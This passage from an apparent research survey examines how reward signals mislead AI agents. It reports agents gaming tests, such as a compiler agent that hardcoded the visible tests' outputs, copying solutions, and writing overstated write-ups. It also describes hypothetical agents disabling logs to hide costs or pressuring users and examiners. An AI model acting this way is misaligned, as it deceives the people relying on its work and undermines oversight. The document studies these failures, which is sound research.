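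Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with live users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain, and their complaints reveal the exploit. This seems right for exploits that leave people without the work they asked for, as both of these did. User complaints don't help with code that satisfies the user at first but causes problems months later.

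Users also say little about work that seems fine. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to label 535,737 exchanges between a company's software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral about the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Most engineers moved on to the next request. A neutral message could mean that the code was good or that nobody had found the fault yet.

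Users' early reactions still contained useful information. The Qwen Team trained one model to imitate the assistant's side of the conversations and another to produce replies more like those users liked and less like those they disliked. The second model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 54.2% for the first.

### Visible and hidden tests

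A test suite can miss faults that already exist when it runs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

The agents could see and run one set of tests, each checking a single feature. A second, hidden set combined features that the specification already required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed.

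Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Anthropic's Claude Code averaged gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under the three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those with one above 25,000 lines. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs were easy to divide into independent parts.

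In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program picked it because its visible score was higher, just as best-of-N sampling can pick the answer whose reward most overstates its quality.

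Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate pieces of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Human supervision reduced the problem in one case but did not remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. The compiler had already passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but on *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs, which it compiled without reporting an error. The standard suite couldn't reveal this fault because it contained only valid programs.

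Searching for longer didn't reliably help either. In earlier experiments, the same group had agents speed up small programs for graphics cards. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up training for a whole model. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up whole-model training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

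### Solutions copied from elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model in any of their experiments, but the Qwen Team trained one on real software faults, using the project's tests as the reward. Those tests check only the finished code, so a successful repair earns the same reward whether the agent worked it out or found it online. Before the main experiment, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. These attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

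The researchers then trained the model with and without a monitor. The monitor examined the agent's commands, the files it opened and its network use, and reduced the reward when it found a forbidden shortcut. The researchers regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new tricks to its list. Averaged over three sets of test problems, the results were:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
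|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the total would choose the model trained without the monitor. Its honest success rate was 20 points lower, but its ability may have fallen by less, since it might have been able to solve some of the copied problems itself. The monitor also defines what counts as a shortcut in these results, so the model trained with it may have learned to avoid detection in ways the table can't show. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem for long-running agents generally, because training and evaluation signals can share blind spots.

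The Qwen Team found a similar problem with web pages. When a judge model scored pages using only the code and some screenshots, training produced longer and longer code that raised the score. A judge that scored pages as a program clicked through them gave better results and didn't reward extra length.

### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

The maintainers of a software project usually want more than passing tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without being told who had written them. They would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Some of these were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original fault.

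The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. The estimate of one half already allows for this inconsistency. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The result is therefore better evidence of how informative a passed test is than of what current agents can do.

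Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a past change often check for that particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. The maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one, so this seems to have been uncommon in their projects.

A maintainer who judges code is still predicting how it will hold up. Measuring decay directly requires changing the code later. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) does this by making agents add features and upgrades to their own earlier code. Each step has its own tests, and most steps also repeat checks from earlier ones, so an agent generally can't pass a step if it breaks what it built before. Agents therefore have to do some of the maintenance their earlier code requires. But code that is unpleasant to work with and still passes would count as a success until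 it caused a later step to fail.

### Research projects

Tests are harder to write for research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead relied on reviewers who already knew the problem well. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

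Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

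While working, each agent could get feedback on its drafts from a separate AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One of the original authors observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had most of the same problems.

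Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported negative results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every error. The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers published most of the material so that others can check their judgement.

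*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that used a more objective measure. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, a problem reflected in the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", so a reader who judged the work only by the write-ups would have rated it too highly.

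In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Comparison with machine-checked proofs

The research agents had no check as immediate and complete as Lean's check of a proof. An agent that makes a mistake on the second day of a long proof can find out that day, and other agents can safely build on whatever passes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, but they can do that before the work begins. So a proof can take weeks without delayed feedback. This suggests that the length of a task matters less than whether mistakes stay hidden while the work continues.

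Other explanations are plausible. Axiom Math's agents had a human proof to follow, while the research agents had to decide what to try. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI systems also found new machine-checked proofs in 2026. But a mathematical question usually states exactly what would settle it, and the two machine-learning questions didn't. Developers can also train models on far more mathematics than original research, because checking the mathematics takes little effort. And companies have good reason to announce their successes, while Kirgis and colleagues published whatever their agents produced.

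A measurable score isn't enough to produce new ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several recent models a research task in which they could repeatedly try to improve a score. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the best combinations all used components similar to known ones.

### Agents that grade their own progress

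Some agents run in a loop without waiting for people or tests. They make a change, decide whether it helped, and continue from there. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied a loop in which an agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator counted the signups, and the agent had no access to it. The researchers kept the agent the same and compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

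- **The agent's own report.** The loop kept any change that the agent had made and explained.
- **A judge model.** A stronger model read the change and the whole page, and rejected changes by default unless it found good evidence for them.
- **The simulated signups.** The loop kept a change only if the number of signups rose.

In all 54 cycles, the agent described its change as an improvement, but signups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. Its reports therefore contained no information about which changes had worked. When the loop relied on these reports, later changes reduced signups to 19% below the level of the best version it had reached.

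The judge model did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had reduced signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements, although Park and Choi had warned it that decorative additions could make the page worse. On another task, where the judge could check success by reading the finished work, it made no false acceptances. Its errors on the website therefore seem to come mostly from being unable to check success that way.

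The third method had an unfair advantage because the same simulator decided which changes to keep and measured the final result. A loop that accepts only increases in signups can't end with fewer than it started with. The simulator also used a fixed formula based on features such as page size and the number of signup steps, so the judge had to infer rules that real customers might not follow. This was a small pilot with one agent, and the signup count was available immediately. On a real website, the count would be noisy and customers might cancel a month later.

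In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to review their search for signs of cheating whenever their score rose. This reduced the share of improvements that weren't real from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-card programs, but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of planning and packing problems.

### Wrong signal or lack of ability

A poor result alone doesn't show whether the signal misled the agent or the task was too hard. The most informative experiments keep the model and task the same and change only the signal. The Qwen Team did this during training by adding the monitor, which greatly increased honest successes, so the original reward must have caused much of the cheating. Park and Choi changed the signal for an already trained agent, so their experiment shows how a loop can go wrong but not what agents learn from training.

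Cursor's repairs are weaker evidence because they had no comparison group. They still fit the explanation well, since both exploits relied on a specific omission in the reward.

In *SpecBench*, the gap between visible and hidden test scores reflects both a missing signal and a lack of ability. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but combining features is harder than writing them separately, and weaker models had larger gaps. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had lacked the signal. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many tests at once. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed, probably because the agents couldn't combine the features.

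The research projects mostly suggest that the agents lacked ability. Owen and Bye's agents had a measurable target, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents got many of the right criticisms, but neither group could make enough use of what it had. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts more weight on the reward signal, arguing that the main obstacle is often checking what an agent did. Both views can be right if developers can't train a skill because they can't reliably reward it.

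The agents may have given up early because their training consisted mostly of tasks that end when a test passes, which gave them little reason to learn when to abandon an approach and start again. Kirgis and colleagues can't test this, because they didn't train the models. Testing it would require training two copies of the same model, rewarding one for finishing and the other for work that experts judged worthwhile. That would take thousands of expert reviews, and each review in their study required days of work by somebody who already knew the problem.

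## Predicting long-term outcomes from early measurements

Detailed expert reviews and waiting for real results both take too long for most training. A developer could instead try to predict the late result from early measurements. How well this works depends on how often the early measurements and the late result disagree. We can't estimate that from experiments like the Princeton shopping study, because researchers designed them to produce a disagreement. There is better evidence from medicine, economics and online platforms, where people have often measured both.

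### Surrogates and Prentice's condition

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as when a cancer trial measures tumour size instead of survival. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) gives the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that US regulators approved early because it improved patients' blood measurements. Later studies confirmed that it also helped patients live longer.

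A good surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once we know someone's surrogate, learning which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their outcome. For treatment W, surrogate S and outcome Y,

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

In the software repair example, passing the tests doesn't meet this condition. Fixes X and Y both pass, but if we know the developer chose X, we still expect 24 units of extra maintenance. Adding a good measure of how hard the code is to change might be enough to meet it.

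### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements, since a single one rarely captures every route by which a treatment works. They use two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records each person's treatment and early measurements but not the late outcome. The second is an older data set that records early measurements and late outcomes but not treatments. The method then has three steps:

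1. Use the older data to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment. Each person's prediction is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

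The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the outcome also influenced who got the treatment, apart from characteristics the analyst has accounted for. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measurements together meet Prentice's condition.
- **Comparability.** The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both data sets.

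The two data sets can't test the last two assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a case where they already knew the long-term outcome. In the 1980s, California ran a randomised trial of a job-training programme for people on welfare. Over the next nine years, the programme in Riverside raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside records and tried to estimate this figure from the early ones. They fitted the prediction model on 13,725 people from three other places.

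| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early effect always had the right sign, but after six quarters it was nearly twice the nine-year figure, because the programme's benefit faded. By then the surrogate index was close to the nine-year figure, seven and a half years before the full results came in, though with only one quarter of data the index had been much too low.

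The researchers could also use the full records to test the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data but roughly held with five or more. Comparability failed even with several years of data, because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may have remained accurate despite this because an equal shortfall in the treatment and control groups cancels out in step 3.

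The estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, six quarters of data show only that the effect on employment is between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, which is called the surrogate paradox. According to Hsiao and Parast, the most famous case involved drugs for irregular heartbeats.

Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared them with a placebo, in patients whose extra beats had already responded to drug treatment. Journal Watch gives the results after an average of 10 months:

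| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

About 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died at the placebo group's death rate, so the drugs seem to have caused about 37 extra deaths. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs, and Hsiao and Parast write that the mistake led to thousands of deaths.

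The trial's investigators couldn't explain the extra deaths, but the drugs almost certainly did some harm that a count of extra heartbeats doesn't measure. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

The paradox can occur even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) splits Prentice's condition into two requirements. The surrogate must carry the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. CAST probably violated the first. In the paper's example of a streaming service, the second is violated because people with more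 free time both watch more and are less likely to cancel.

Suppose 80% of a streaming service's members have plenty of free time. They watch 10 hours a week, and 2% of them cancel within six months. The other 20% are busy, watch 4 hours a week, and cancel at a rate of 20%. In these records, 6 extra hours of viewing go with an 18-point lower cancellation rate, or 3 points per hour. If an extra hour actually lowers everyone's cancellation rate by 1 point, a forecast based on these records gets the direction right but predicts three times the true effect.

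The sign can flip if a change affects the two groups differently. Say a redesign leads members with free time to watch an hour more and busy members to watch half an hour less. Average viewing rises by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 hours,

so the forecast is a 2.1-point fall in cancellations. But members with free time were going to stay anyway, so suppose the extra hour makes no difference to them. If each lost hour makes a busy member 10 points more likely to cancel, the redesign raises cancellations by 5 points among busy members and by 1 point overall.

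### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many randomised experiments can avoid part of this problem. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) compare each past experiment's effect on viewing with its effect on retention. Random assignment makes free time about equal in each experiment's two groups, so differences in free time no longer distort the comparison.

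But the groups are never perfectly equal. If one happens to contain more people with free time, it will show more viewing and fewer cancellations even if the change did nothing. The researchers correct for this by splitting each experiment at random and measuring the early effect in one part and the late effect in another. They also assume, roughly, that extra viewing affects retention in the same way for everyone, so their prediction for the redesign could still be wrong.

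Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, apply a similar idea to 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They find evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in this data. To predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days, they use the past experiments with the most similar early effects. This method worked better than the alternatives they tried, but it requires many long experiments because each one counts as a single observation.

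Hsiao and Parast use completed studies to estimate the probability of a paradox in a new one. They fit a model of how the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies across studies, then use it to simulate the new study's outcomes, for example 500 times. The estimated probability is the share of simulations in which the treatment does harm.

### How often effects reverse on online platforms

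Online platforms have probably compared early and late results more often than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that the early and late effects of a change usually have the same sign. They also suspected that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

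The most detailed figures come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 altered versions. It used the first 14 days of data to forecast each version's average effect over 63 days. The forecast and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

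This figure includes cases where neither the forecast nor the 63-day results showed a significant effect, so it overstates how well early data identify the good changes. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% also had a significant benefit over the full 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. However, the forecast identified only 65% of the versions with a significant 63-day benefit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that two-week tests are probably still worthwhile, because running about 53% more of them would make up for the missed opportunities.

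The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely. If a version adds 1 unit of viewing a day for two weeks, the average turns negative only if the version then loses more than 14/49 (about 0.29) units a day over the next seven weeks. A smaller loss would count as agreement, even if it continued for years.

Over time, the size of an effect changes more often than its sign. At Pinterest, showing notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

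Workshop participants said that reversals were more common in three areas: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. Games can earn more at first by pushing players to spend, then lose revenue as those players leave. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after an earlier workshop, had already described two of the content cases.

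| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users | After a month, activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more items viewed | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |
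| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |

In the Facebook ranking experiment, the protections against clickbait and against pages built to show advertisements mattered most. People click on this content but seem to use the site less once they have seen enough of it. In a one-month test, removing the protections would have looked better than keeping them.

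Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, especially if obviously bad, so nobody learns whether the effect would have reversed. Long experiments are expensive, and companies mostly reserve them for their most important changes. The claim that reversals are rare is therefore based on the judgement of experienced people rather than a measured rate.

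### What this implies for training AI systems

The platforms' experience is good evidence against assuming that every early signal misleads. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant without knowing their late effects should normally prefer the one that does better early on. Workshop participants found it hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which uses the early effect on a measure to predict the later effect on the same measure. They mostly judged forecasts by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect.

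The exceptions are more worrying for assistants, because flattering advice can appeal at first and disappoint later, as clickbait does. If the comparison holds, reversals may be more common for personal advice than for the average website change.

Most product tests use an early measure to compare a few versions that people designed for reasons other than raising that measure, such as making a page easier to use. Training instead searches a huge range of behaviour for whatever scores highest, which favours behaviour that the signal overrates. A participant in the 2026 workshop described how people can cause the same problem. Suppose that past experiments show a strong link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, which would improve the early measure without giving anyone a reason to stay. The past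 experiments would not reliably predict the long-term effect of this change, because none of them tested a change designed to exploit the measure.

An internal Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it was among those that reached the most people, especially the top 1–2%, than if it was an average post. This suggests that popularity can be a worse guide to quality among the most popular posts, which are the ones a search for the highest score selects, though it doesn't prove that ranking by popularity caused the problem.

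Optimising a surrogate can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers a company should target. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Estimates of the treatment's effect based on the study's surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A rule that maximised the index did about as well as one trained on actual revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power. An algorithm that chooses whom to target also has far fewer ways to exploit errors in the surrogate than one that writes free-form text.

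*Impatient Bandits* (2023) considers using a surrogate index as the reward for a recommender system that learns as it runs. Surrogacy and comparability must both hold for the actions the system learns to take, and the paper recommends testing them. Comparability is especially doubtful for a language model, because training can produce behaviour that was absent from the data behind the index. For example, if an earlier assistant mostly reassured people when reassurance was justified, its records might show that relieved users stayed healthy. An index built from those records would give a high score to a new model that reassures everyone.

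The outcomes in the platform studies were also mostly business measures, such as viewing, visits and revenue. These measures count a dependent user as a success at every date, so they show no reversal. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect users' satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The low rate of reversals in activity is therefore weak evidence of how often people end up worse off.

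Developers usually lack the late outcomes needed for a surrogate index for advice like that about the stomach pain. They could generate these outcomes with a language model, as in simulated hindsight, but that adds another assumption. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the simulated responses must be valid surrogates for people's real short-term responses, and that those real responses must be valid surrogates for the long-term outcome.

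A developer can recheck a surrogate whenever the model changes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a small sample of expensive, trusted scores to correct cheap scores from a judge model. In a test with 4,961 prompts and five policies, they needed trusted scores for only 5% of the sample to rank pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at about one fourteenth of the cost. They also check whether the correction still works for each policy. An adversarial policy failed this check, so the method gave no estimate of its score.

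The same check could in principle use late outcomes from a random sample of each new model's conversations, but it might take eight months to discover a missed diagnosis and learn that the surrogate had failed.

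## Rewarding later outcomes, and rewarding approved plans instead

A developer who can't predict a late outcome can wait for it and reward it directly. This avoids relying on a surrogate, but it slows training and lets the agent earn reward by influencing whatever the developer will eventually measure. A method called MONA instead trains the agent one step at a time and rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be.

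### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Forecasting is a convenient test of outcome rewards, because events eventually settle each question. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news:

1. The researchers choose a cutoff date and show the model only articles published before it.
2. The model reasons about the question four separate times, and each attempt ends in a probability p.
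3. Another model, which can read later news, determines whether the event happened.
4. An attempt earns ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. Training favours attempts that score above the average of the four.

This reward favours honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76, because the reward heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

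On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model was barely better than answering 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model search the web itself, using more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. After training, its stated probabilities matched the real frequencies 30–40% better, and it learned to search less.

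Both studies used past events, so they didn't have to wait for outcomes. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents instead made forecasts each evening on 500 questions about the next day. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, attached rewards to the stored forecasts and updated the models. Over eight days, the forecasts of three small models generally improved.

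About 36% of the questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the researchers discarded them. This wastes data and could bias the training if the discarded questions differ from the rest, as questions about postponed events might. The agents could also look up betting odds, so they may have partly learned to find other people's forecasts.

A forecaster can't change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, so it can get more reward only by forecasting better. Advisers and coding agents, however, change the outcomes that would determine their reward.

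### Rewarding a quarter's profit

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler in which a language model does the buying for 90 days. If the model fails to fill a customer's whole order, that customer orders less in the following weeks. When the researchers trained a model on a daily score for restocking single items, the score rose but the 90-day profit fell.

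They then rewarded the profit at the end of the quarter. They restored a saved business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model run it from there to the end of the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the saved run, and 0 otherwise. All four attempts had the same past and the same luck afterward, so any difference in profit came from the model's decisions.

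Training used only 16 of these starting points. In 8 of them, all four attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those. On a business it hadn't seen before, its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 a quarter, but the standard error of the difference was $1,133, so the drop could be due to chance. Its behaviour changed more clearly, with the model withdrawing its protection against short deliveries 1.0 times a quarter, down from 5.8 before training.

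Even with a 90-day reward, an agent could save money in the last week by leaving customers short, because they would not cut their orders until after the quarter ended. The grader therefore subtracts an estimate of the orders the business will lose over the next 28 days, so this outcome reward still relies partly on a forecast.

### What waiting costs

A simulator can produce outcomes without the delay, but a developer who trains on real outcomes has to wait for them. If the developer waits for each batch of results before updating the model, a one-day delay allows 365 updates a year, a 30-day delay allows 12, and an eight-month delay allows one. The developer could instead keep updating the model and use results as they arrive, but those results would come from an earlier version of the model.

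Algorithms can correct for this by giving each recorded action a weight. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and the current one chooses it 2% of the time, the weight is 0.2. The weight for a long text is the product of its tokens' weights, so it soon becomes extreme. A weight of 1.01 per token gives a total of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and a weight of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. Bansal and colleagues weight each token separately and cap the weight at 4, which avoids extreme values but makes the correction inexact. Weighting also can't correct for behaviour that the old policy never tried, because there are no recorded results to weight.

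### Revising a provisional reward

A developer can avoid the pause by giving a best-guess reward now and correcting it later. Many algorithms change the policy in proportion to the reward, so a second update can make up the difference between the guess and the corrected reward. In the earlier software example, monthly revisions would rank fix X below fix Y after two months. But if X causes a single outage in month twelve, training favours X for a year before the correction, and by then the policy may have changed too much for the second update to undo the error.

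Advertising systems that predict late purchases do something similar. All the forecasting studies withheld the reward until the answer was known, so they don't test how well revision works for language models.

If developers revise rewards in light of later outcomes, an agent also gains an incentive to hide from them any evidence that would lower its reward.

### Signals grounded in the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a general case for rewarding outcomes. It argues that language models mostly learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. The paper proposes using "grounded" signals that measure effects, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a fitness coach. A person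 can also provide a grounded signal, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good.

No single signal measures everything a person wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and gradually correct its choices based on the user's satisfaction. If maximising some signal began to cause distress, the reward would change. They accept that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue goals over long periods.

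Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent could game any of these signals. A fitness agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, and a Spanish tutor could bribe or threaten the examiner. Also rewarding the user's satisfaction doesn't help if the agent can pressure the user into reporting it. A network that chooses among exploitable signals will still choose an exploitable one. Developers currently deal with such tricks by watching the agent and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can foresee the intervention and plan around it.

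Byrnes also predicts that these agents would be indifferent to whether people live or die. That prediction concerns future systems that learn mainly through reinforcement learning, and Byrnes says it doesn't apply to today's language models, which get most of their habits from human writing. The objection about measurement requires only that an agent can affect the measurement and that training gives it credit for doing so. Silver and Sutton seem right that a rater's foresight limits what an agent can learn, but measuring real effects doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with the measurement.

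### Longer windows reward longer plans

Suppose the coding agent can also switch off the log that records maintenance work, at a cost of 1 unit.

| Plan | Immediate signal | Twelve-month signal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X | 10 | −14 | −14 |
| Fix Y | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fix X and switch off the log | 9 | 9 | −15 |

With the immediate signal, training favours plain X, and switching off the log only loses a point. With the twelve-month signal, plain X scores lowest, but X with the log switched off scores higher than Y. Extending the window brings the maintenance costs into the reward, but also gives the agent a reason to hide them. A longer window still helps if the agent can't reach the log, or if the developer has another record of the costs.

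Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired plan with a high return that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. In the example, X alone scores −14, and switching off the log alone loses 1.

### How MONA changes the update

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA score an action at step i as follows:

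- ordinary reinforcement learning: Rᵢ + γRᵢ₊₁ + γ²Rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: Rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, either a person or a model trained on people's judgements, makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the example, ordinary reinforcement learning credits switching off the log with the 24 points of maintenance costs that later go unrecorded. MONA scores the same step at −1 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no use for the step gives it an approval of 0, so the agent does better by leaving the log on, even if the overseer doesn't suspect a cover-up. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made of steps that look useful to the overseer.

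Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a useless step sound useful.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rewards were the same, and the methods differed only in whether a later reward counted towards an earlier step.

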